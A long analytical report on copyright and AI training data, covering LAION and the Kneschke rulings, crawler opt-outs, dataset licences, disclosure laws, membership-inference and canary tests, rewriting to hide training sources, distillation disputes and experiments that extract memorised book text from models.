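Andy Baio's "data laundering" essay suggested that companies avoid accountability and legal liability when non-commercial bodies collect the data for them. LAION's case fits his description well. Beaumont's announcement thanks Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, for computing resources. LAION recommended its LAION-5B dataset for research and advised against using it for finished industrial products. Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way* finds that developers largely ignored this warning, and that Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were trained partly on the dataset.

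A German case has partly tested the legal half of Baio's claim. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures from a stock agency's website to compare it with its description. He lost in Hamburg in 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025. According to the appeal court's press notice, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), the court held that LAION could rely on the general exception for text and data mining because the agency had not opted out in a valid form. It also held that LAION could rely on the exception for scientific research, which owners cannot opt out of.

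LAION's non-profit status mattered only for the research exception. A company that had downloaded the same photograph for the same purpose could have used the general exception. The lower court had thought the opt-out was likely valid, and if it had been, LAION's status would have decided the case.

Kneschke tried to show that LAION was not independent, because German law withdraws the research exception from an organisation if a private company has a decisive influence over it. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, the court found that donated computing power and a $5,000 payment for data access did not amount to control over LAION's research. Some members worked for Google or Stability AI, but that did not amount to control either, so long as they did not run LAION on their employers' behalf. The court also found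 that commercial use of the finished dataset did not make LAION commercial. On this reading, a company can pay for much of a dataset's production, employ some of the people who make it and build a product on the result, and the non-profit will still count as a research body.

LAION distributes links, so anyone who trains on the dataset has to download the pictures again, and the ruling about LAION's download does not cover those copies. In Europe, a company would need the general mining exception, which is subject to opt-outs and may not cover training. According to headnotes to a Munich decision, published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's database of laws and judgments, the exception covers copies made while preparing training data but not those made while training the model. An adviser to the EU's top court has since taken a broader view, discussed below. If the Munich court is right,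 a company that trains on the dataset is more legally exposed than LAION, the non-profit that compiled it.

Baio's point about accountability holds up better. In *Questions, answered*, LAION tells owners who want a picture removed that there is nothing to remove, because the dataset contains only links, and that the website hosting the picture is the one to contact. LAION also says that Common Crawl did the crawling, and that any dataset in circulation with actual images must have been made by other people. Each answer is reasonable alone, but together they leave a photographer with nobody in the chain who will deal with the complaint. The non-profit step offers companies less legal protection than Baio feared, but it does spread the responsibility around.

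The Hamburg ruling is not final. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reproduces the notice of a hearing before Germany's Federal Court of Justice on 3 September 2026. Days after that date, Preiss reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) that the judges were poised to refer the dispute to the EU's top court. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the decision.

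### Refusing the crawlers

Website owners usually ask crawlers to stay away with a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers that should stay out and the parts of the site they should avoid. Compliance is voluntary. LAION says that Common Crawl followed these instructions and that LAION's own dataset therefore reflects them.

Robots.txt protects authors less than it seems to, because they often don't control the file. An illustrator whose work is on Pinterest cannot change Pinterest's robots.txt. In their survey *Copyright Infringement Issues and Mitigations in Data for Training Generative AI*, Arnaudo, Coppola and colleagues (2025) point out that crawler controls work worst for copyright owners who lack technical skills or do not run the sites that host their work. They add that Common Crawl's founders did not set it up mainly to feed generative models. Site owners who allowed its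 crawler ten years ago were hardly consenting to that use.

Owners who control their sites may also have to choose between appearing in search results and keeping their work out of AI. French press publishers complained to their country's competition authority that they could not let Google index a page for search while keeping it out of the company's generative AI. A publisher that depends on search traffic can't realistically refuse both. Arnaudo and colleagues also report that the publishers doubted whether crawlers respected their refusals.

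Kneschke's stock agency prohibited "automated programs" from downloading content, both in its terms of service and in its website's source code. German law requires an opt-out for online material to be machine-readable, and the appeal court found that a sentence in ordinary language did not meet this standard in 2021, when LAION made its copy. Bird & Bird explain that the court tied the standard to the technology available at the time. Kneschke argued that tools such as ChatGPT can read terms of service, but they were not in general use in 2021. The same sentence might be a valid opt-out today, since language models can easily process it.

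Under the ruling, the developer must generally show that there was no opt-out. If there was one, the owner must show that it was machine-readable on the date of copying. The owner therefore needs to know when the developer copied the work, but LAION's published columns do not include a download date.

An opt-out also does not remove copies that already exist. LAION accepts removal requests on privacy grounds from people who appear in a picture, and deletes the entry from the data it controls. It cannot recall older versions that circulate on file-sharing networks, and the deletion would not change a model trained on one of those versions.

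### Licences that change along the way

LAION recorded no licence for its images. Other datasets come with a licence, but it may be wrong. Arnaudo and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of training datasets by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group. The audit found that a large portion of the material carried a different licence from the one its creator had chosen, often a more permissive one. Arnaudo and colleagues say such errors arise when people lose or replace the original licence while collecting and curating the data.

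These errors matter because datasets pass from one user to another. Suppose a university publishes a set of annotated stories for non-commercial research only. Someone merges it with twenty other sets and uploads the collection under a licence that allows any use. A company trains a model on the collection, and another company puts the model in an app. The university's restriction would be lost even if both companies followed the licence they saw and no one intended to launder anything.

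Relying in good faith on a dataset's label can protect a developer, because the US rule on copyright management information covers only those who knew or should have known what was missing. That knowledge is harder to prove when someone else attached the wrong label. But a developer who has read an audit that found such errors can no longer be confident that a public dataset's label is right.

An accurate licence may not settle the matter either. Arnaudo and colleagues note that people can lawfully collect data for one purpose and still lack permission to train a commercial model on it. They expect the risk to be lower in fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adapts a model to particular tasks, because those datasets are smaller and developers select them more carefully. But users also fine-tune image generators to imitate a single artist, and in those cases they deliberately choose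 that artist's work.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025), staff of two California legislative committees treat the loss of credit as a routine part of preparing data, writing that the web content developers use is "downloaded, copied, filtered, scrubbed of attribution, and tokenized". "Scrubbed" suggests deliberate deletion, which does happen. Anthropic, for example, removed headers and footers from books. LAION's software, however, never collected credits, so there were none to delete. The photographer goes uncredited either way, but the distinction could matter in court because the US rule is about removing information.

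### Finding the pirated books

Books are easier to trace than pictures because nearly every published book has a title page and most recent ones have an ISBN, the number that identifies an edition. Anyone could also download Books3. The Pile's documentation listed it as a source, and Meta named it in the paper on its first Llama model. So journalists could obtain the files, read the ISBNs in the text and look them up in a catalogue of published books. Authors could then search the results for their own names.

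Such a search gives strong evidence that a book is in Books3. To connect the book to a particular model, an author also needs evidence that the model's developer used Books3. Meta's paper provided that evidence for Llama, but later developers had an obvious reason to disclose less.

LibGen, one of the two shadow libraries from which Anthropic downloaded books, has a growing collection of millions of titles and its own catalogue. A search of the catalogue shows whether a pirated copy of a book is available, but not which books a company downloaded or when. Evidence of a company's downloads has so far come mainly from lawsuits. In the Bartz case, such evidence let the judge match the authors' titles to the copies that Anthropic had downloaded.

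Downloading a book doesn't prove that a company trained a model on it. The download is enough to support a claim that the company pirated the book, and this report later discusses how courts have treated such copies. But an author who wants to know whether her novel shaped a model needs the training record, and Anthropic took its spreadsheet of training mixes back from the authors' lawyers.

### What the disclosure laws require

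Two laws now require developers to publish information about their training data even if nobody sues them. One is the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to cover older ones. In the template, providers name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains from which they scraped the most content. They describe licensed and other private data in more general terms, and they don't have to list individual works.

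California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop a generative system, including their sources or owners, roughly how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The law applies to systems that generate content, whether text, images, video or audio, that "emulates the structure and characteristics" of their training data. It may therefore cover specialised generators, such as music models, that are too narrow to count as general-purpose in Europe.

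These summaries are more useful when the developer trained on a public dataset than when it crawled the web itself. If a summary names LAION-5B, a photographer can search that dataset's list of web addresses for her own. If the developer did its own crawl, a summary following the European template would probably list Pinterest but not her personal website. California's question about copyright is even less informative. Copyright covers most modern writing and photography from the moment of creation, so almost any developer that used the open web has to answer yes.

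A summary can also miss material that arrived through another model. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, warns about training one model on text generated by another. If the first model learned from a proprietary archive, some of what it learned can pass to the second. The second model's developer could then truthfully report using synthetic data without knowing about the archive.

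Hohensinner and colleagues also find that the major developers keep the origins of their data secret, mainly for commercial reasons. Their literature search ended in March 2025, before either duty began, so it shows how little developers disclosed voluntarily but not whether the laws have changed this. Even the California committee staff had to rely on press coverage of a leak for their GPT-4 figures, which put the training data at about 13 trillion tokens. Publishing a model's weights does not solve the problem, because the weights contain no links back to the training data. Meta lets people download recent Llama models but has not released the data used to train them.

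A recent European case shows how this secrecy can hurt a copyright owner. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google, alleging that it had used articles from the publisher's news sites to train Gemini, and a Budapest court referred questions to the EU's top court. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports the advisory opinion that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave on 3 November 2026, which the judges may not follow. Szpunar considered the questions about training inadmissible, partly because nothing showed that the articles had been in Gemini's training data. He added that Article 4 of the copyright directive normally permits training anyway, provided that developers avoid obvious pirate sites and other unlawful sources.

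Szpunar would exclude shadow libraries from the exception, but that proviso is hard to enforce against a developer that keeps its sources secret. An author can't object until she discovers that the company used such a library. If no dataset, leak or court order reveals the sources, the remaining option is to run statistical tests on the model.

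## Statistical tests of whether a work was used, and how rewriting weakens them

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A model should predict the text of a novel it was trained on slightly more accurately than that of an equally difficult novel outside its training data. A novelist can run this test without any dataset record if she has her text and access to the probabilities the model gives each token.

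### How a test works

The simplest version measures loss and takes four steps:

1. Run the novel through the model and compute its average loss per token.
2. Do the same for similar novels that the developer did not use.
3. Set a threshold that few of the unused novels fall below.
4. Flag the novel as used if its loss is below the threshold.

The false positive rate is the share of unused texts that the test wrongly flags. The true positive rate is the share of used texts that it correctly flags. A stricter threshold reduces both, so researchers usually fix the false positive rate, at 1% for instance, and report the true positive rate at that level. They also report the AUC, or "area under the curve", which summarizes performance over all thresholds. The AUC is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen used text as more likely to have been in the training data than a randomly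 chosen unused one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

A test can do well on average and still be useless for supporting an accusation in a particular case. Carlini, Chien and colleagues therefore argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that researchers should report how many training items a test identifies at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less. Most earlier tests did badly by that standard.

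Suppose an authors' group tests 1,000 books, of which a developer used 100. The test flags 20% of used books and 5% of unused ones. It therefore flags 20 of the 100 used books correctly and 45 of the 900 unused books wrongly, so more than two-thirds of its flags are false. The absence of a flag is also weak evidence, because the developer used 80 of the 935 unflagged books, or about 9%, compared with 10% of the whole list. If the developer had used 500 of the books, the same test would produce 100 correct flags and only 25 false ones. The probability that a flagged book was used therefore depends on how likely its use was before the test result was known, which the test cannot measure.

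Plain loss also misleads when a text is simply easy to predict. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, compared it with four tests that try to correct for this:

- subtract the loss that a second model, called the reference model, gives the same text;
- divide the loss by the size of the text after compression, since repetitive text compresses well;
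- subtract the average loss on slightly altered versions of the text;
- average the loss over only those tokens that the model found least likely.

A newer correction uses the model's uncertainty before it sees each token. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, compute a score of roughly

L − λH

where L is the text's loss, H is the average uncertainty (entropy) of the model's predictions, and λ sets the strength of the correction. If two texts have the same loss, the score treats the one with higher uncertainty as the likelier training text, because its words were less obvious. The gains are modest. The new score improved the average AUC by up to 3.5% and the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate by up to 5.1%.

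### Why single works are hard to detect

Duan and colleagues ran their five tests on models with up to 12 billion weights that had been trained on The Pile, the text collection that included Books3. They knew which texts the models had seen because The Pile has a separate test portion that was kept out of training. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code from GitHub.

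They found two main reasons. First, developers train large models on so much text, usually going through each document about once, that a single document has little effect on the weights. Second, ordinary writing often repeats phrases found elsewhere. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia article left out of training still appeared somewhere in the training data. A model can therefore be trained on much of an article's wording without being trained on the article itself.

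Earlier papers had reported AUCs of about 0.8. Many compared old texts, which the model could have seen, with texts from after its training data ended. *DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with a benchmark of 165 books from before and after the models' cutoff dates. Its test gives a model a real passage from a book among several paraphrases and checks whether the model picks the real one. The test works on chatbots that do not disclose probabilities, and on those it identified suspect books with an average accuracy of 72%.

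Such comparisons can mislead because old and new texts differ in other ways. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) points out that newer articles mention newer events and may cover different subjects. A test that seems to detect training may only be detecting when the texts were written. Reviewers and fans have also had more time to quote an older book, so a model could recognise a passage without having trained on the book itself.

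Better tests exist, but they need far more computing. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried one of the strongest, which involves training many reference models, some on data that includes the text and some on data that does not, and checking which group the suspect model resembles. They trained more than 4,000 models, with up to about a billion weights each. When they used a typical amount of data and showed each text to the model once, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for their largest model it was 0.553. In a smaller model it rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when they halved the data and trained on it twice. Tests that need less computing therefore give weak results at least partly because a model retains little trace of a text it has seen only once.

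*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the most carefully controlled experiment. The Allen Institute for AI had published enough about its small OLMo 2 model for outsiders to repeat the last stage of pretraining exactly. The researchers repeated that stage but replaced some of the data with documents of their own. These came from 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair the new model would see. The institute's original model, trained on the same data without the additions, served as the comparison.

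For documents that were new to the model, one exposure reduced the average loss by 0.022, which raises the probability of a typical token by about 2%. The used document gained more than its unused partner in 85.4% of pairs, so the effect is real. But documents varied so much that even with the twin as its reference model, the main test reached an AUC of only 0.767 and identified 3.8% of used documents at a 1% false positive rate. At those rates, if a developer had used 5% of the tested documents, only 17% of the documents the test flagged would have been used. Plain loss without a reference model did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.519.

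The results were better for short, formulaic texts. With a separate threshold for each kind of document, Banaei and colleagues detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of research papers. Repetition also improved detection. The test identified 79% of research papers that the model was trained on eight times, though that figure is rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition. A famous text that appears across the web is therefore much easier to detect than a little-known novel. Even a novel that appears in several pirated collections, as *The Lost Night* does, would reach the model only once if the developer removed duplicates.

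Most of the evidence remains after a model is turned into a chatbot. Banaei and colleagues put both models through the institute's usual further training, and 89% of the average effect remained.

### Testing a collection

Small effects add up over many works. With the twin as reference, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. This approach suits a newspaper or a large publisher, which has thousands of works to test, much better than a novelist with three books.

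But nobody outside the experiment would have the twin. With an earlier published version of the same model as the reference, the test needed 87 pairs instead of 13. It needed only 14 with a reference that the researchers could have trained from the institute's recipe, but the makers of leading commercial models do not publish such recipes.

The unused works also have to be comparable to the works being tested. Training on research papers made other research papers easier for the new model to predict, even ones it had never seen. This gain was larger than the extra gain from training on the paper itself. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused research papers with unused StackExchange posts, the test wrongly concluded in more than 99.9% of trials that the papers were in the training data. A publisher of thrillers could make the same mistake if it compared its list with cookery books,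 and testing more titles would make it more confident in the wrong answer.

### Whether anyone can know the error rate

Zhang and colleagues doubt that membership inference can ever prove that a commercial model was trained on someone's work. To call a low loss suspicious, the work's owner has to know how low the loss would have been if the developer had left the work out. The direct way to find out is to train the model again without the work. Outsiders do not have the data, the exact method or the money to do this, so they cannot reliably estimate the test's false positive rate.

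Zhang and colleagues argue that the proposal to compare a published work with its unpublished drafts does not solve the problem, because publication also changes the rest of the web in ways the drafts cannot show. In their example, J.K. Rowling chooses her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability, because the name appears throughout encyclopaedia entries, reviews and fan writing. Some authors who sued OpenAI offered ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence, but the same objection applies, since the model could have learned the plots from Wikipedia.

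This argument is convincing for a famous book but weaker for an obscure one, which few other pages quote or discuss. It also concerns only cases where the test is the sole evidence. In a civil case, an owner normally has to show only that her claim is more likely true than not, and a test result could add to other evidence, such as a leaked file list or a record of downloads. She would still need some idea of the test's error rate to say how much it adds.

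Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as sounder: extraction, random markers and watermarks. In extraction, the model outputs a long passage that it is very unlikely to have produced by chance. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between extraction and the results of membership tests, so a text may fail those tests and still be extractable. Owners have to add random markers and watermarks before anyone collects the work.

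### Marker texts

Marker text can reveal whether a work was used as training data, much as the nonexistent streets mapmakers used to draw could reveal that a rival had copied their map. A newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to each article and record it. Later, it would test whether the model assigns a higher probability to the real number than to others the newspaper could have chosen.

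This gives the test a known error rate. Suppose the newspaper picks one marker at random from 1,000 candidates. Because the choice is random, a model that was not trained on the article has at most a 10 in 1,000 chance of ranking that marker among its ten most probable. If the newspaper accuses the developer only when the marker ranks that high, its false positive rate is at most 1%. The test does not require retraining the model. The reasoning fails if people read the marker and repeat it elsewhere, so the marker should look like meaningless text that only a crawler would collect.

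A model also has to memorize the marker, and early results were discouraging. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted markers in public-domain books and worked with a team that trained a 1.3-billion-weight model on 3 trillion tokens of text, including those books. Repeating a marker 100 times within a book was not enough to make it detectable. A 100-token marker repeated 1,000 times was detectable, with an AUC of 0.748, but those repetitions add 100,000 tokens to a book, and the average book in their collection had 98,000. Markers with unpredictable wording worked better than ordinary sentences.

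A novelist wouldn't double the length of her book with gibberish, so Meeus and colleagues suggest hiding markers in the code of web pages, where readers don't see them, or spreading them across a large body of work such as a newspaper's archive. They deliberately chose a model that would memorise little, so a larger one might need fewer repetitions. Developers often delete repeated passages before training, so *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting slightly different versions of a marker, which software that removes only exact repeats would miss.

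Watermarks spread the signal through the whole text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the writing software favours words from one of them. A model trained on enough of this text comes to favour the same words. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers can detect this even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked. The method suits text that a machine writes or edits, but few novelists would let software change their wording.

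Neither method helps with the books already in Books3, because nobody planted anything in them. A developer who rewrites the text before training could also defeat a random marker without knowing it was there.

### Training on rewritten copies

*Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses "data laundering" for a different practice from the one Andy Baio described. A developer has a language model rewrite someone's texts, keeping the meaning but changing the style or structure, then trains only on the new versions. The developer can then say that the originals were never in the training data, and a test on the originals would seem to confirm it.

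Li and colleagues took 200 texts, trained an existing model further on half of them, and kept the other half for comparison. When they trained a Llama 2 model on original Wikipedia articles, the loss test separated used from unused texts perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. When they trained it on rewritten articles and ran the test on the originals, the AUC fell to 0.539. The share of used texts that the test caught at a 5% false positive rate fell from 100% to 4%, slightly below the 5% expected from guessing. Four other tests did almost as badly, with AUCs of at most 0.603.

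Those figures are for one style of rewriting. Across ten other styles, the loss test on the originals averaged 0.645 with a Llama 2 model. Rewriting therefore hides much of the evidence but often leaves some.

As a remedy, the researchers propose synthesis data reversion (SDR), which tries to imitate the unknown rewriting. The owner starts with her texts and some comparable texts that the developer did not use. She has a second language model rewrite opening sentences in each of 23 kinds of writing, such as news reports and interviews, and measures how confidently the suspect model continues each one. High confidence suggests that the suspect model trained on something similar. She then tries the five most promising kinds on whole texts and keeps the one that best separates her work from the comparison texts.

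The second stage refines the instructions. The owner gives the suspect model the start of a rewritten text and compares its continuation with her version. If the styles differ, she uses the second language model to revise the instructions, and she keeps the revision only if it improves the separation. Finally, she rewrites her texts and the comparison texts in the same way and runs an ordinary test on both. Her wording only has to be close enough to the developer's for the test to detect that the suspect model was trained on similar versions.

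SDR recovered part of the lost signal. The table gives the loss test's average results on Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion weights, for rewriting styles that are not among the 23 on SDR's list.

| Training texts | AUC on originals | AUC with SDR | Caught at 5% false positives, originals | Caught at 5% false positives, SDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.627 | 0.755 | 9.2% | 22.9% |
| Hacker News discussions | 0.542 | 0.627 | 6.3% | 8.7% |
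| General web pages | 0.584 | 0.673 | 7.2% | 13.0% |

The Wikipedia result is only slightly better than the test in the 1,000-book example, where most accusations were false. SDR still worked when the developer had rewritten the texts with GPT-4o and the owner used a different model, Claude or DeepSeek.

A method that tries many rewritings and keeps the most incriminating one could find a pattern by chance. To check for this, Li and colleagues ran SDR on a model that had trained on neither the texts nor any rewritten version of them. The AUC was near 0.5, about what guessing would produce. An owner in a real dispute should run the same kind of check, because each additional rewriting raises the risk of a chance match.

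The drop after rewriting looks more dramatic than it usually would because the test started from a perfect score. Li and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on 100 texts each and passed over those texts 30 times, which gave the models ample opportunity to memorise them. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks, notes that membership tests are much more effective on fine-tuned models than on pretrained ones. In the OLMo experiment, where the model saw each document once among billions of words, the loss test had an AUC of 0.519 on the originals, barely above chance, so rewriting could hardly have made it worse. Nobody has shown that SDR works under those conditions. Li and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to a company that fine-tunes a model on a few hundred of someone's stories.

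There is some evidence that changing a text weakens the signal in pretraining too. Banaei and colleagues trained a model on the source files of some research papers, then tested it on text from the PDF versions. About a third of the effect remained, though with only 271 pairs the true figure could be anywhere from a tenth to a half. Duan and colleagues found that the tests classified a training text as unused after a tiny fraction of its words were changed. A developer may therefore hide its sources by accident while cleaning or converting files.

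A developer has to copy a novel before a model can rewrite it, so rewriting hides the evidence of copying but does not undo it. Training on the rewritten versions may also infringe if they keep protected expression, such as the novel's dialogue and scenes in different words. Laundering in this strict sense can therefore leave an author with a valid claim about the copying but no practical way to discover that it happened.

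### A presumption against later models

The evidence weakens further when models are trained on other models' outputs. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that learned from copyrighted books. Its developer filters obvious copying out of its outputs and uses them to train a second model, which then helps train a third. A US author who sues for infringement normally has to show that the defendant had access to her book and produced something substantially similar. The third model may not produce any similar passages, even though its abilities came partly from the books.

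Mukherjee and Chang propose to change who has to prove what. They borrow from the "fruit of the poisonous tree", a rule in US criminal law that usually keeps prosecutors from using evidence that an illegal search led to. Their version would work as follows:

1. A court finds that a first model's training infringed copyright and that fair use does not excuse it.
2. The author offers initial evidence that a later model is "principally derived" from the first.
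3. The court presumes that the later model is tainted, and its developer has to prove otherwise.
4. If the developer fails, the court chooses a remedy.

A later model would count as derived if its developer started from the first model's weights, merged them into another model, or trained substantially on the first model's outputs. Fine-tuning a lawfully trained model on a company's own documents would not normally count. The stated reason for shifting the burden of proof is that developers hold nearly all the records. Patent law has a similar rule for secret manufacturing processes, under which the accused manufacturer may have to prove that it used a different process.

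A developer could rebut the presumption with records showing that its model has an independent and lawful origin, which might include fingerprints of every dataset, licences, and a history of the earlier models that contributed to it. It could also show that it has removed the taint by retraining on clean data or by making the model unlearn what it learned from its predecessor, with independent experts checking the unlearning. Mukherjee and Chang would let courts consider membership tests here, but only as supporting evidence because of the tests' error rates. That caution is wise, since courts relying on a test that misses most used texts would also clear most models that had unlearned nothing.

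If the developer had no answer, a court could order it to switch off the affected part of a model, keep the model off the market for as long as lawful development would have taken, or pay royalties. Destroying the model would be a last resort.

The authors expect critics to say that the rule would discourage innovation. They reply that developers would turn to lawful data, as music companies turned to licensed streaming after courts shut down the file-sharing service Napster. They concede that large firms may find the record-keeping easier to afford, and hope that standard certificates for clean datasets would reduce the cost for small ones. Another worry is that the rule would weaken fair use, because a valuable new purpose for the third model could not excuse infringement by the first. They accept this in order to close the loophole.

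Mukherjee and Chang's rule is less satisfactory when the later model contains none of the author's expression. They say the rule would not protect style or ideas, but it would let an author act against a model that had learned only grammar and storytelling technique from an earlier model, if a court had ruled against the earlier one. Such a model would not count as a copy under the Copyright Office's view, which treats weights as a copy only if they retain protected expression. The legal scholar Mark Lemley, whose work they discuss, has warned that treating later products as tainted too readily could punish useful ones that infringe nothing.

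The proposal may also rarely be triggered, because developers can settle before a final judgment. Mukherjee and Chang describe one such settlement, the $1.5 billion proposed in the Bartz case. Since the judge there had found the training itself to be fair use, it is debatable whether Claude would have counted as a poisonous tree. An author would also need some initial evidence of derivation, which a secretive developer withholds. The proposal would help most when a court has already ruled against the developer of the first model and a later developer has openly said that it used that model. Copyright law currently has no such rule, and no US court is bound to adopt it.

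### When an AI company is the source

Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and American AI companies were among those objecting to it in 2026. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

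They have a point, because developers everywhere use distillation and it is not in itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic object because their terms of service restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. Reuters quoted an unnamed US official as saying Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

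The complaint resembles the one authors make about AI companies. In both cases, someone spent a great deal producing text, and a competitor trained on it without permission and sold the result. A Chinese developer could even use the American companies' own defence that it extracted only general patterns. But a novelist owns the copyright in her novel, while an AI company has little claim to text its model wrote by itself, because US copyright requires a human author. The company has to rely mainly on its contract with the customer.

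AI companies can also detect copying more easily than authors can. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for accounts that send suspiciously large numbers of questions, but a novelist cannot see who downloads her book from a shadow library. If Mukherjee and Chang's rule were law, the companies' evidence could help authors. Proof that a Chinese model was distilled from an American one would also prove derivation. If authors had already won a ruling that the American model's training was unlawful, the presumption would apply to the Chinese model when its developer offered it in the United States, and the claim would belong to those authors.

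## Experiments that recover training text from models

Extraction means getting a model to output text from its training data. It can give much stronger evidence than a membership test, and it is the main way to test the claim that models keep some of an author's expression.

### The probability of a passage

To test a passage, researchers give a model the opening and see whether it continues with the author's words. The software normally picks each token partly at random, so the model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The useful measure is therefore the probability of success, which is the product of the probabilities that the model gives each correct token:

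p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token after the prompt, p₂ the probability of the second given the first, and n the number of tokens. The product equals e^(−nL), where L is the model's average loss on those tokens.

Researchers usually test 50 tokens, or about 37 words. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, the probability p of producing the whole passage in one attempt is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so the passage will appear in most attempts. At 0.9 per token, p is about 0.005, as in the earlier example. The chance of seeing the passage at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so at 0.9 per token someone would need roughly 135 attempts for an even chance.

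Researchers can run the original passage through the model once and read off the probability of each token, instead of trying to make the model generate it. Companies that sell access to chatbots seldom reveal these probabilities, so the most detailed evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download.

A model can reproduce a passage without having memorised it. A chatbot will repeat a sentence from a novel if the prompt contains it, and any competent model can guess a short, ordinary phrase. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often such guesses succeed using OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. It correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of Wikipedia passages from its training data and for 1.8% of comparable passages it had never seen. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore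 false positives. The researchers also tried a published extraction method that had worked on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It worked just as well on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

Their remedy is to run the same test on similar text that the model cannot have seen, and to claim memorisation only for passages that score higher. If a passage scores higher than all 99 of 99 such controls, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. This guarantee depends on the controls being comparable to the passage, a weakness it shares with membership tests. The problem is much smaller with 50-token passages, because unseen text almost never scores nearly as high as well-memorised text.

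### Two hundred books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) report the largest test on books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, which they revised in July 2026. They tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books from Books3. For each book, they moved a 100-token window through the text ten characters at a time, used the first half of the window as the prompt and calculated the probability that the model would generate the second half. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 windows.

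They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted passage. The table gives coverage for six of the books. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Book | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 1 65B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Pythia 12B |
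|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3% | 2.6% | 34.8% | 58.2% | 0.4% |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 81.2% | 16.2% | 67.3% | 30.6% | 1.9% |
| *The Alchemist* | 49.1% | 2.9% | 11.9% | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| *Beloved* | 12.5% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 9.6% | 0.3% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The table makes memorisation look more common than it was. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2% even in Llama 3.1 70B, the model that memorised most. Much of what the models reproduced from these books was copyright notices, publishers' addresses and author biographies, which appear in many other places. The sample also leans towards famous books. The researchers drew half of it at random and picked the rest, including well-known novels, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.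 Andrea Bartz's *The Lost Night* was not among them.

An author can learn very little about her own book from a model's average memorisation rate, which can be low even when the model has memorised some books almost entirely. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, and AI companies have used similarly low rates to call memorisation a rare bug. Yet the same model had memorised nearly all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The measured share is below 100% partly because the Books3 file includes a foreword and an appendix that the model had not memorised.

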